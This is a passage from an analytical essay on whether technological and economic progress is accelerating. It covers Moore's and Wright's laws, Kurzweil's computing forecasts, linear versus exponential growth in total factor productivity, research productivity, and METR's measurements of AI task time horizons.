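Christiano's best argument for acceleration concerns farming societies. If population grew fivefold from year 1 to 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period. But this result depends heavily on the size of the later increase. If population only doubled from year 1 to 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold rise before year 1. The usual estimates give a 42-fold rise, and they are uncertain enough that 100-fold is possible. Christiano accepts that the data for this period may be too poor to show acceleration.

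A gradual industrial take-off best fits the evidence since 1250. It can explain the long stagnation in English productivity, the unexpectedly fast growth of the nineteenth century and the lack of acceleration since 1950. The simple hyperbola gets the last two wrong. Hanson's preferred model allows for a slow transition to industry, but it implied faster growth after 2000 than occurred. For the period before 1250, the data can't show whether growth was exponential, slowly accelerating or merely irregular.

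Even if growth came in bursts, more could follow. Roodman notes that Hanson's modes also lead to a singularity if they continue, because each would last less than a hundredth as long as the one before. If industrialisation was the only take-off, one case isn't enough to estimate the chance of another. Christiano's conclusion from the long record was "maybe, maybe not", and he thought it better to look at what is happening in technology.

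## Do individual technologies improve exponentially?

Estimates of world output before 1800 are largely guesswork, but data on individual technologies are much more reliable. Companies and government agencies have recorded what a transistor, a tonne of aluminium or a watt of solar capacity cost each year, often for decades. Many of these costs have fallen roughly exponentially, but at very different rates. The cost of computing, Kurzweil's main example, has been among the fastest to fall.

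### Moore's law and Wright's law

In the mid-1970s Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years. Researchers now also use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year. If $p$ is the cost of one unit, $p_0$ its starting cost and $a$ the rate of improvement, then

$$p = p_0e^{-at}.$$

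Wright's law is older. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed, from the costs of building aeroplanes, that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production, $x$, is the total number of units ever made:

$$p = Bx^{-w}.$$

Here $B$ is a constant, and each doubling of $x$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-w}$. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. Under Moore's law, costs fall over time whatever anyone does, whereas under Wright's law they fall only if people keep making the product.

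The two laws are nevertheless hard to tell apart. Suppose cumulative production itself grows exponentially, so that $x = x_0e^{gt}$. Then $t = \ln(x/x_0)/g$, and putting this into Moore's law gives

$$p = p_0e^{-(a/g)\ln(x/x_0)} = p_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-a/g}.$$

This is Wright's law with $w = a/g$. For solar panels, cost has fallen by about 10% a year, and around 2013 production was doubling roughly every three years. Those figures make $w$ about 0.43, so the same history can be described either as a 10% fall in cost each year or as a 26% fall with each doubling of production.

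Wright's law and Moore's law give different predictions once production growth speeds up or slows down. If solar production began to double every 18 months, Wright's law would imply that costs fall by about 18% a year, while Moore's law would still imply 10%. If annual production stopped growing, the next three doublings of cumulative production would take about four years, nearly nine years, and 17 years. Under Wright's law, costs would then stop falling exponentially, even if engineers were nowhere near a physical limit.

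Production can't grow exponentially forever, because markets fill up. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026) finds that the adoption of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, follows very similar S-curves. After adoption levels off, factories still make replacements, but production has lost its main source of growth. If Wright's law is right, steady exponential improvement happens mostly while a technology is spreading.

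### How well do the laws predict?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used hindcasting, as Roodman did for world output. They fitted each law to the data up to a past date and compared its forecasts with later costs. One law, which combined Moore's and Wright's, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

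Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's was close behind. The two performed similarly because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. The database had no good examples of production growing any other way, so it could not show which law is right. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly ahead. When one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too.

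A forecast is more useful with a margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, obtained one by treating cost as a random walk with drift. If $y_t$ is the logarithm of cost in year $t$, then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock. Each shock is permanent. A bad year moves the starting point for every later year, and costs feel no pull back towards an old trend line.

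Forecasts go wrong because future shocks accumulate and because the forecaster can only estimate $\mu$. If the estimate uses the last $m$ yearly changes, the expected squared error $\tau$ years ahead is

$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right),$$

measured in units of the estimated variance of the yearly shocks. The $\tau$ term comes from the shocks and the $\tau^2/m$ term from the estimate of the trend. With five yearly changes, this is 2.4 for a forecast one year ahead and 200 for one 20 years ahead, so the typical error is about nine times as large. Using 16 yearly changes roughly halves the error at 20 years.

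Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 forecasts. Errors grew with time much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implies, because a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. After they allowed for this, the model matched the data well.

Two of their results count against a general acceleration. First, forecasts based on longer histories were more accurate, as expected if each technology improves at a roughly constant rate. If doubling times had been shrinking quickly, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. Second, progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years, whereas a widespread acceleration should have made it faster. However, few of the records are long enough to test this second result.

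### A wide spread of rates

Farmer and Lafond give an average rate of cost change for each technology. The table shows some of these rates as yearly falls in cost and as halving times.

| Technology | Fall in cost per year | Years for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.8 |
| Hard disks | 44% | 1.2 |
| Transistors | 39% | 1.4 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 7 |
| Wind turbines, Denmark | 4% | 17 |
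| Beer, Japan | 3% | 23 |
| Milk, United States | 2% | 35 |

All these technologies improved roughly exponentially, but at different rates. The median rate in the sample is about 7% a year. Only five of the 53 technologies improved faster than about 11% a year, and all five are computer hardware, lasers or DNA sequencing. Kurzweil drew many of his examples from this group.

The sample also favours successes. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including crude oil, petrol, cane sugar and nuclear power. They dropped these because they wanted to forecast technologies that were improving. Some of the 13 may have been improving too slowly for the improvement to show in a short, noisy record. But coal costs about what it did in 1890, after inflation, and nuclear electricity has become two or three times more expensive.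 The price of solar panels, by contrast, fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

Bias from which technologies have data in the first place is harder to correct. Both teams used whatever data they could find, and Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of costs and production, which excludes a product that failed after three years. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 series, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, just before the oil crisis raised the industry's costs. Simple price series can also understate progress because they miss improvements in quality, such as how much more a television does now than an early one did. The tests give good evidence that successful technologies often improve exponentially for a few decades, but they can't show how often a new technology succeeds.

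### Computing since Kurzweil's forecast

Kurzweil made the stronger claim that computing performance per dollar has grown faster than exponentially. In 2001 he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The points curved upwards on a log-linear plot, where exponential growth would be a straight line. He estimated that performance per dollar took three years to double between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001.

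He chose "famous" machines, and machines often become famous by being unusually good for their time. The upward curve is still credible, because Farmer and Lafond cite other long-run studies of computing that found the same pattern. They suggest that Moore's law is a reasonable approximation only over periods of 50 years or less.

The doubling time has not kept shrinking. The formula Kurzweil fitted to his machines implies a doubling time of about eleven months by 2025. The best current records are for graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once and now do most AI work. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 models that the chip maker Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks 24 AI chips from several companies and weights each by how much buyers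 spent on it.

| Period | What the figure covers | Years for performance per dollar to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 to 1950 | Kurzweil's machines | 3 |
| 1950 to 1966 | Kurzweil's machines | 2 |
| About 2001 | Kurzweil's machines | 1 |
| 2007 to 2025 | Nvidia GPUs, 32-bit arithmetic | 2.5 |
| 2007 to 2025 | Nvidia GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic | 2.0 |
| 2023 to 2025 | AI chips, weighted by spending | 1.7 |

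Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* uses another dataset and finds similar doubling times of 2.5 years for all GPUs and 2.1 years for those used in machine learning. These rates are far faster than any in chemicals or energy. But they are close to the rate of the 1950s and 1960s, and they fit ordinary exponential growth at least as well as faster-than-exponential growth.

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 20,000 trillion calculations per second, his estimate of the capacity of a human brain, by about 2023. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 175 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's figures. That is roughly a hundredth of what he expected, or a sixtieth if his $1,000 is in 2001 dollars. If performance per dollar kept doubling every 1.7 years, chips would reach his figure in about 2036 or 2037. Kurzweil had thought that a hundredfold error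 in his estimates would move his dates by only six years or so, because he expected the doublings to keep getting faster.

Even the current rate somewhat overstates the hardware's progress, because the figures use each chip's theoretical peak, which real programs seldom reach, and leave out electricity and cooling. Some of the growth also came from changes that engineers can't repeat indefinitely. A chip can usually do twice as many operations per second if each number takes half as many bits. AI programs tolerate the loss of precision, so designers moved from 32 bits to 16, then to 8 and 4, and few halvings remain. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that dedicated hardware and special circuits for AI raised performance in 16-bit arithmetic about tenfold.

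Progress was also uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Someone judging the trend in mid-2024 might have thought it had ended.

### Do new S-curves take over from old ones?

Kurzweil attributes long exponential trends to new methods taking over whenever old ones reach their limits. Computing is the best example. He lists five successive methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

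A limit did arrive, though it came earlier and affected speed, not the number of transistors. A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes per second. Desktop processors went from about 33 million steps per second in 1990 to 1 billion in 2000 and nearly 4 billion in 2004. The heat that a chip gives off rises roughly as

$$CV^2f,$$

where $C$ is the electrical capacitance that it switches, $V$ the voltage and $f$ the clock speed. While engineers could lower the voltage with each smaller generation of transistors, they could raise the clock speed without melting the chip. In the mid-2000s they could no longer lower it much, because small transistors leak current. Twenty years later the fastest desktop chips ran at only about 6 billion steps per second. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) describes the same plateau or marked slowdown in power use and in single-thread performance,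 the speed at which a processor works through one sequence of instructions.

Performance per dollar kept rising because designers put more processors on each chip, working in parallel. This supports Kurzweil's claim, although parallelism was not the successor he named. It also brought fewer benefits than the earlier approach, in which shrinking transistors made chips faster and cheaper to run at the same time. Among Nvidia's best GPUs, the launch price rose by 23% a year from 2007 to 2025, and power use rose from 171 watts to 1,100. Parallel chips also help little with work that must be done one step at a time.

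Whether the succession held therefore depends on how broadly we define the measure. Calculations per dollar kept growing exponentially, but clock speed did not. The measure needs to be chosen before the thesis is tested, because otherwise a defender can always switch to the broader one afterwards.

Airliner speed, by contrast, stalled because most airlines did not want the next S-curve, supersonic flight, even though engineers could build it. Jet airliners were cruising at about 900 kilometres per hour by 1960, several times as fast as the airliners of the 1930s, and they cruise at about the same speed today. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but only two airlines bought it. It burned far more fuel per passenger than slower jets, and its loud sonic booms kept it from flying at full speed over land. Manufacturers worked instead on fuel use, range and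 safety, which mattered more to airlines.

The same thing has happened inside GPUs. The 64-bit performance of Nvidia's top chips peaked in 2022 and then fell, although scientists still use 64-bit arithmetic in simulations. Nvidia had given the space on its chips to the low-precision arithmetic that AI customers wanted. Physical limits didn't cause the decline, because the best 2025 GPU from its rival AMD was 63 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic than Nvidia's.

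Single technologies often don't follow a smooth S-curve. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) cite a 2005 study of 14 technologies in which performance rose in steps with long flat stretches between them. In their own study, they used 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components to track the level that the best 1% of products reached on 29 measures of performance. They counted any yearly gain of more than 26% as an advance. Of the 63 bursts of advance, 49 lasted a single year.

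They also report that the first year supplied 79% of the gain in the three years after an advance began. That figure is weaker evidence, because they chose windows that start with a large gain. A more reliable finding is that the next advance is hard to predict. When M'Hamdi and Jeong added 20 facts about the market, such as the number of competing manufacturers, to a simple forecast based on past advances, the forecast became less accurate. Long-run trends can be fairly predictable even when nobody can predict the year of the next jump.

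New methods sometimes replace old ones in time to keep a trend going, but nothing guarantees it. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, argues that S-curves are empirical regularities, not causes, and that careless use of them makes contested changes look inevitable. The same caution applies to a chain of S-curves, because someone has to invent each successor and enough people have to want to pay for it.

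### Why better numbers need not mean more usefulness

The technical properties engineers measure can grow at very different rates from the benefits buyers want. In computer chess, exponential growth in computing power produced a steady linear rise in ratings.

A technology can improve much faster than the tasks it is used for, partly because most tasks have several parts. Take a journey with six hours in the air and three hours getting to and from the aircraft. Doubling the speed of flight cuts the total from nine hours to six, so the journey is only one and a half times as fast. Even an infinitely fast aircraft would make it only three times as fast. Computing has a similar bottleneck in memory. For Nvidia's GPUs, 16-bit performance per dollar grew by 41% a year, but the rate at which a dollar's worth of chip can move data in and out of memory grew by only about 8%. A program that spends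 most of its time waiting for data therefore gains far less than 41% a year.

Many buyers also have no use for the best performance. In the typical category that M'Hamdi and Jeong studied, about 4% of the components on offer reached even half the record level. The study counted catalogue entries rather than sales, so the share of sales could be different if a few products are very popular. Still, manufacturers probably wouldn't keep offering so many modest components if nobody bought them. A faster part may bring no benefit in a washing machine, and fitting it may require an expensive redesign.

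Each time a product's price halves, the buyer saves less than the time before. A fall from $100 to $50 saves $50, and the next halving saves $25, though both are the same step on a log-linear plot. For someone who buys the same amount every year, all the halvings after the first can never together save more than the remaining $50 per unit.

Usefulness can also rise faster than the engineering measure when a technology becomes cheap enough for a new use. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival to solar power that cost a third as much in 2013 and never got cheaper. If solar costs fell by 10% a year, after about 11 years each would be equally likely to be the cheaper option. A buyer who considered only price would have no reason to choose solar for the first decade and then a good reason to switch, even though solar's rate of improvement had not changed.

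## Is progress across the whole economy speeding up or slowing down?

Some technologies improve much faster than others, so economists need a single measure of progress across the whole economy. They usually use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. In the United States, the percentage growth rate of TFP has declined since the 1950s, but the absolute amount added each year has hardly changed. Economists disagree about whether this means technology is slowing down.

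### How economists calculate TFP

Nobody observes TFP directly. Economists start with a formula for output,

$$Y = AK^{\alpha}H^{1-\alpha},$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital such as machines and buildings, $H$ is hours worked and $A$ is TFP. The exponent $\alpha$ is about 0.3, roughly the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Economists then subtract the growth that capital and labour explain. If output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours by 1%, capital accounts for 1.2 percentage points (0.3 × 4) and hours for 0.7 (0.7 × 1). TFP growth is the remaining 1.1%.

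Anything else that changes output also ends up in TFP. Better schooling raises it, unless economists count workers' skills separately, and so does a better match between people and jobs. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) cites an estimate that 20 to 40% of recent decades' growth in US output per hour came from women and black men moving into work that suited their talents. That gain wasn't a new technology. TFP also misses some technology, such as a free online encyclopaedia, which adds little to measured output however much people value it.

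Economy-wide TFP can grow slowly even while machines improve quickly, because machines do only part of the work and the parts that improve more slowly hold down the total. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026, preliminary draft) estimates that the productivity of capital in key US sectors has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than labour productivity and general efficiency combined.

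### Constant amounts or constant percentages?

Most growth theory assumes that TFP grows by a constant percentage each year, which makes its growth exponential. Philippon argues that it grows by a constant amount. If US TFP in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. Each increase is 2.45% of the 1947 level, not of the current level, and the difference becomes large over 50 years.

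| Years since start | TFP if it gains 0.0245 a year | Yearly growth rate | TFP if it grows by 2.45% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.45% | 1 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.97% | 1.27 |
| 25 | 1.61 | 1.52% | 1.83 |
| 50 | 2.23 | 1.10% | 3.35 |

Philippon fitted a linear model and an exponential model to US total factor productivity (TFP) from 1947 to 1983. The two looked equally good over that period, so he used each to predict TFP from 1984 to 2019. The linear forecast stayed close to the actual figures, and the exponential forecast ended far too high. He also made ten-year forecasts for 23 countries between 1890 and 2019. The linear model was more accurate in every country, and the exponential model's errors were 30 to 60% larger.

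On one standard measure, which counts workers' education separately, US total factor productivity (TFP) growth fell from about 2% a year in the early 1950s to 0.5% after 2010. Philippon thinks most of this slowdown is an illusion, because a constant yearly gain is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. The yearly gain declines only slightly on this measure, and doesn't decline at all when he includes education in TFP. In his model, living standards can still rise by larger amounts each year, because better technology makes it worthwhile to invest in more machines.

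A single straight line can't extend very far into the past before TFP reaches zero, so Philippon joins several lines with different slopes. In Britain, growth began between 1650 and 1700, and the yearly gain roughly quadrupled around 1830. In the United States, the yearly gain more than tripled around 1933, which he links to electrification. TFP has therefore accelerated over the centuries, but only at a few points.

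The two models differ on how much an early invention helps later ones. If the American productivity boom of the 1930s had happened 20 years sooner, the exponential model implies that output per hour would now be about twice as high, because all later growth would have multiplied the head start. The linear model implies it would be about 15% higher. Philippon finds the doubling implausible. Many readers will agree, but intuitions about how the twentieth century might have gone are weaker evidence than the forecasts.

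### Is the linear model really better?

*Report likelihood ratios*, a LessWrong essay, compared how probable each model makes the US data since 1954. In the simplest comparison, the data were about 50 times as probable under the linear model. But TFP growth also became less erratic over this period, and a linear model reproduces this automatically because ups and downs of a fixed size become smaller percentages of a rising total. When the ups and downs could shrink in both models, that factor fell to 1.56. Someone who initially considered the two models equally likely would then give the linear model only a 61% chance of being the better one.

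The breaks make the linear model very flexible. Philippon's line for Britain, with three breaks, has 11 adjustable numbers, compared with two for a plain exponential. When the essay gave both models the same breaks, the exponential fitted the British record since the Middle Ages better by a calculated factor of 3,742. The essay treats the exact number as unreliable because the software may have missed the best fit.

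Another essay, *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, finds Philippon's evidence for the twentieth century convincing but points out that his model doesn't explain why the breaks should become larger or more frequent, as faster long-run growth seems to require. One reader replied by simulating 133 years of exponential growth with realistic noise, and found that a line with a single bend consistently fitted the simulated data better than an exponential.

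Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) answered some of these objections in *Is Growth Additive?*. They let the trend in both models change over time. They started with a 90% probability that the exponential model was right and updated it according to how well each model predicted TFP ten years ahead. Data up to 1960 could not separate the models, but by 2022 the probability of the linear model was close to 100%. The result held when they allowed the size of the ups and downs to change three times, and when they gave the exponential model one more break than the linear one.

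This largely answers the objection about erratic growth, at least for the United States, and Jones and colleagues limit their main claim to that country in a later version. It doesn't prove that TFP follows a straight line, and they accept that they could not rule out a curve that bends upwards less than an exponential does. Still, US TFP since the war is hard to reconcile with growth at a constant percentage rate, and even harder to reconcile with growth at a rising percentage rate.

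### How much research does growth need?

A forecast of TFP also needs an account of what produces it. A common model is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cL^aA^b,$$

where $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is research effort and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $a$ sets how much extra research helps. If $a$ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent $b$ sets how existing technology affects new research. It is positive if earlier discoveries make research easier overall, as better microscopes do, and negative if researchers have already made the easiest discoveries and the next ones take more work.

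Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate, $cL^aA^{b-1}$. If research effort stays fixed, the model is the same as Sandberg's equation for knowledge, with $b$ in place of $\varphi$, but steady growth in research effort changes the outcome.

| Value of $b$ | If research effort stays fixed | If research effort grows steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Growth rate falls towards zero | Growth settles at a steady rate |
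| Exactly 1 | Growth is exponential | Growth rate keeps rising |
| Above 1 | Growth is hyperbolic | Growth reaches a singularity sooner |

The economist Paul Romer assumed in 1990 that $b$ was 1, so that a fixed number of researchers could keep the economy growing exponentially. In his model, adding researchers also makes growth permanently faster. If research effort grows exponentially, technology follows a double exponential, as in Kurzweil's model of computing. But research effort has risen many times over while growth has not sped up, and the economist Charles Jones concluded in 1995 that $b$ must be below 1.

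When $b$ is below 1, each advance makes the next percentage point of growth harder to achieve, so research effort has to increase to compensate. If research effort grows at rate $n$ and technology at a steady rate $g$, the two effects balance when $an = (1-b)g$, which gives

$$g = \frac{an}{1-b}.$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, research effort must grow by 4% a year to keep technology growing by 2%. If $b$ is 0 instead, research effort only needs to grow as fast as technology, and if it stops growing, technology gains a fixed amount each year, as on Philippon's line.

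A country can increase research effort for a while by moving people out of other jobs, but the share of people doing research can't exceed 100%. Cold Takes' *Past and future of economic growth paper* quotes Charles Jones's conclusion that growth in income per person ultimately depends on population growth.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity, defined as the percentage growth in technology per unit of research effort. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research on maize and soybean seeds grew more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009, but yields grew no faster. Research productivity for new drugs fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2014. For cancer, each published clinical trial was associated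 with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006.

Bloom and colleagues found that research effort across the US economy had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of about 41. At that rate of decline, the country has to double its research effort roughly every 13 years to keep growth steady.

We can use the research equation to make rough estimates of $b$ from these figures. Chip research grew by nearly 7% a year while transistor numbers grew by about 35% a year. If $a$ is 1, then $1-b$ is about 0.2, so $b$ is about 0.8. That is not far below 1, the value at which a fixed research team would produce exponential growth. For the whole economy, the same method gives a $b$ of about −2. But these estimates depend on $a$. If duplication reduces $a$ to 0.5, $b$ for the whole economy rises to about −0.5.

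Philippon notes that the result for chips also depends on measuring progress in percentages. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years for 42 years, which multiplied it by about two million. Research effort rose only 18-fold, so the number of transistors added per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold. Both calculations are correct, but Bloom and colleagues measure the research needed to sustain exponential growth, while this one measures the transistors that research adds.

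Across the whole economy, research productivity still declines when progress is measured by absolute gains instead of percentage growth. The yearly gain in US TFP has been roughly constant since 1933. If research effort rose 23-fold over about the same period, the gain per unit of effort fell by a similar factor. Philippon accepts that a linear model doesn't necessarily explain this decline. Some of it could be a measurement error, because official figures for research spending leave out much of the tinkering that once drove invention.

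### Where did the growth go?

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, asked separately whether research produces fewer ideas and whether ideas produce less growth. They used patents as a measure of ideas and linked them to census records of American companies from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research spending rose overall but fell among publicly listed companies, which helps explain why studies of those companies had found a decline.

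Extra research also appeared to produce more patents than before. A company that doubled its research spending typically obtained about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 39% more by the mid-2010s. Fort and colleagues found that the link between patents and growth had not weakened either. At the start of the period, a company whose stock of patents grew ten percentage points faster over five years had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012 to 2017, the difference was 3.7 points.

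The growth that companies had in common, regardless of what happened to their patents, declined after the early 1990s. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Economic Innovation Group, a think tank where Goldschlag works, points out that if low research productivity is the main constraint on growth, a large supply of artificial researchers could remove it, but if the constraint lies elsewhere, they might produce many more inventions without much more growth.

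The patent results conflict less with those of Bloom and colleagues than the titles suggest. Fort and colleagues counted new patents per unit of research, while Bloom and colleagues measured percentage growth per unit of research. In the research equation, with $a$ at 1, new technology per researcher is $cA^b$ and percentage growth per researcher is $cA^{b-1}$. If $b$ is between 0 and 1, the first rises as technology advances and the second falls. Rising patents per dollar are therefore evidence against $b = -2$ but consistent with $b = 0.8$.

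This comparison assumes that a patent represents the same amount of new technology in every decade. Fort and colleagues checked this by counting citations and breakthrough patents, which also rose relative to research spending. But many ideas never become patents, and those ideas might have become harder to find.

Their method also can't separate a weaker economy from weaker spillovers, the benefits that companies get from one another's inventions, because both would reduce the growth that all companies share. If inventions now spread less widely, research does less for the economy even if inventors benefit as much as before. Bloom and colleagues would count that as lower research productivity, although ideas would be no harder to find.

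### Has research become less disruptive?

Citations offer another way to study progress. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) analysed about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reasoned that a disruptive paper makes the work before it less relevant, so later researchers cite the new paper without citing its sources. Their score is

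$$CD = \frac{n_1 - n_2}{n_1 + n_2 + n_3},$$

where $n_1$ is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, $n_2$ is the number that cite both, and $n_3$ is the number that cite only the references. The score runs from −1 to 1. Its average fell by more than 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by more than 75% for patents between 1980 and 2010.

Holst and colleagues (2024) traced most of this decline to gaps in the data. If a database lists no references for a paper, $n_2$ and $n_3$ are both zero, so a single later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Most of these papers did have references, but the databases had failed to record them, especially for older work. Suppose 10% of old papers and 1% of new ones score 1 because of this error, and every other paper scores zero. The average score then falls from 0.10 to 0.01, a 90% decline, even though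 the research has not changed.

Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains after they remove the faulty records. They may be right, but that doesn't show the decline was as large as they first reported. Reference lists have also become longer, which lowers disruptiveness scores because later papers are more likely to share at least one source with the paper being scored. Even a real decline in disruptiveness wouldn't necessarily slow productivity growth. Chips, for example, improved enormously over decades in which engineers mostly refined the same basic device.

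### The record to late 2026

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years and close to its average since the Second World War. Unlike TFP, output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment.

The figure looks better against Philippon's linear trend. If US TFP had kept rising each year by 2.45% of its 1947 level, it would now be about 2.94 times that level and growing by 0.83% a year. With the usual extra investment in equipment, output per hour would grow by about 1.2% a year. Actual growth was about 0.9 percentage points faster, a gap that a modest boost from AI might produce.

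It is also well within ordinary variation. A reader commenting on *Is growth linear, not exponential?* calculated that annual US TFP growth since 1955 has had a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. If AI permanently raised growth by half a point, and yearly variation stayed the same, it would take about 19 years of data for the increase to reach two standard errors.

Several other things could have raised output per hour. Companies may have bought more equipment, laid off their least productive workers or moved into industries with higher output per worker. Spending on data centres can also raise output per hour in the industries that build and supply them, before anyone uses the computers to work more efficiently.

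AI could equally be having a larger effect than the total shows. Gains in some industries may offset weakness in others, and some benefits to users never appear in measured output. Companies may also need years to reorganise their work around a new technology. American productivity didn't speed up until around 1930, decades after the first electric power stations opened. A better test would compare companies that adopted AI early with similar companies that didn't, and measure whether the early adopters' output rose by more than their extra labour and equipment could explain.

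## Is AI improving exponentially, and could it speed up everything else?

Detecting a modest boost from AI in productivity figures could take many years. Tests of AI systems give results much sooner, and on the best known, METR's time horizon, the scores of leading systems now grow about tenfold a year. If AI becomes able to replace researchers and other workers, it could restore the old feedback loop in which a richer world had more people, who had more ideas.

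### How METR measures time horizons

METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. The average of their successful times is the length of the task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. If the chance depends on the logarithm of length, the curve is

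$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $P$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the task's length in human time, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, $P$ is one half. METR does this for each leading model and plots the horizons against release dates on a log-linear plot. The slope of the best-fitting line gives the doubling time.

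Raising the success threshold above 50% makes the horizon much shorter but hardly changes how fast it grows. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of 6.75 hours and a 99% horizon of about 16 minutes. As long as $\beta$ is the same for every model, all three horizons double at the same rate. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, but would need many more very short tasks to measure the 99% horizon.

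A model can consistently succeed at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and consistently fail at others. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Is the growth exponential?

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they would have reached only about seven hours.

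METR had published several other doubling times in January, which depended on the models and tasks included:

| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original 170 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | Original 170 | 165 |
| Since 2023 | Revised 228 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | Original 170 | 109 |
| Since 2024 | Revised 228 | 89 |
| November 2026 update | With new, longer tasks | about 110 |

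Growth has clearly been faster since 2024, so a single exponential doesn't fit the whole record. But in hyperbolic growth the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the November figure is longer than the 89 days METR reported in January. The table therefore looks more like a change from one exponential to a faster one. Growth from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months is about 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, which also shows no sign of a further speed-up.

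Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the faster pace to companies rapidly spending more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. That spending can't keep growing so fast once it makes up a large share of total spending. Growth had not slowed by November.

The choice of tasks matters almost as much as the choice of models. When METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. The lengths of the longest tasks were also the least certain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that lasted eight hours or more.

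This uncertainty makes individual forecasts hard to score. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, guessed that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought this was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But the 95% range for that model was 5.3 to 66 hours, and in November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original guess.

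One possible bias would affect the doubling time itself. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have had stronger programmers on the harder tasks, and lacks the data to check. Strong programmers finish sooner, so the recorded lengths of hard tasks would be too short. METR would then underestimate both the newest models' horizons and the rate of growth.

### Other measures of AI progress

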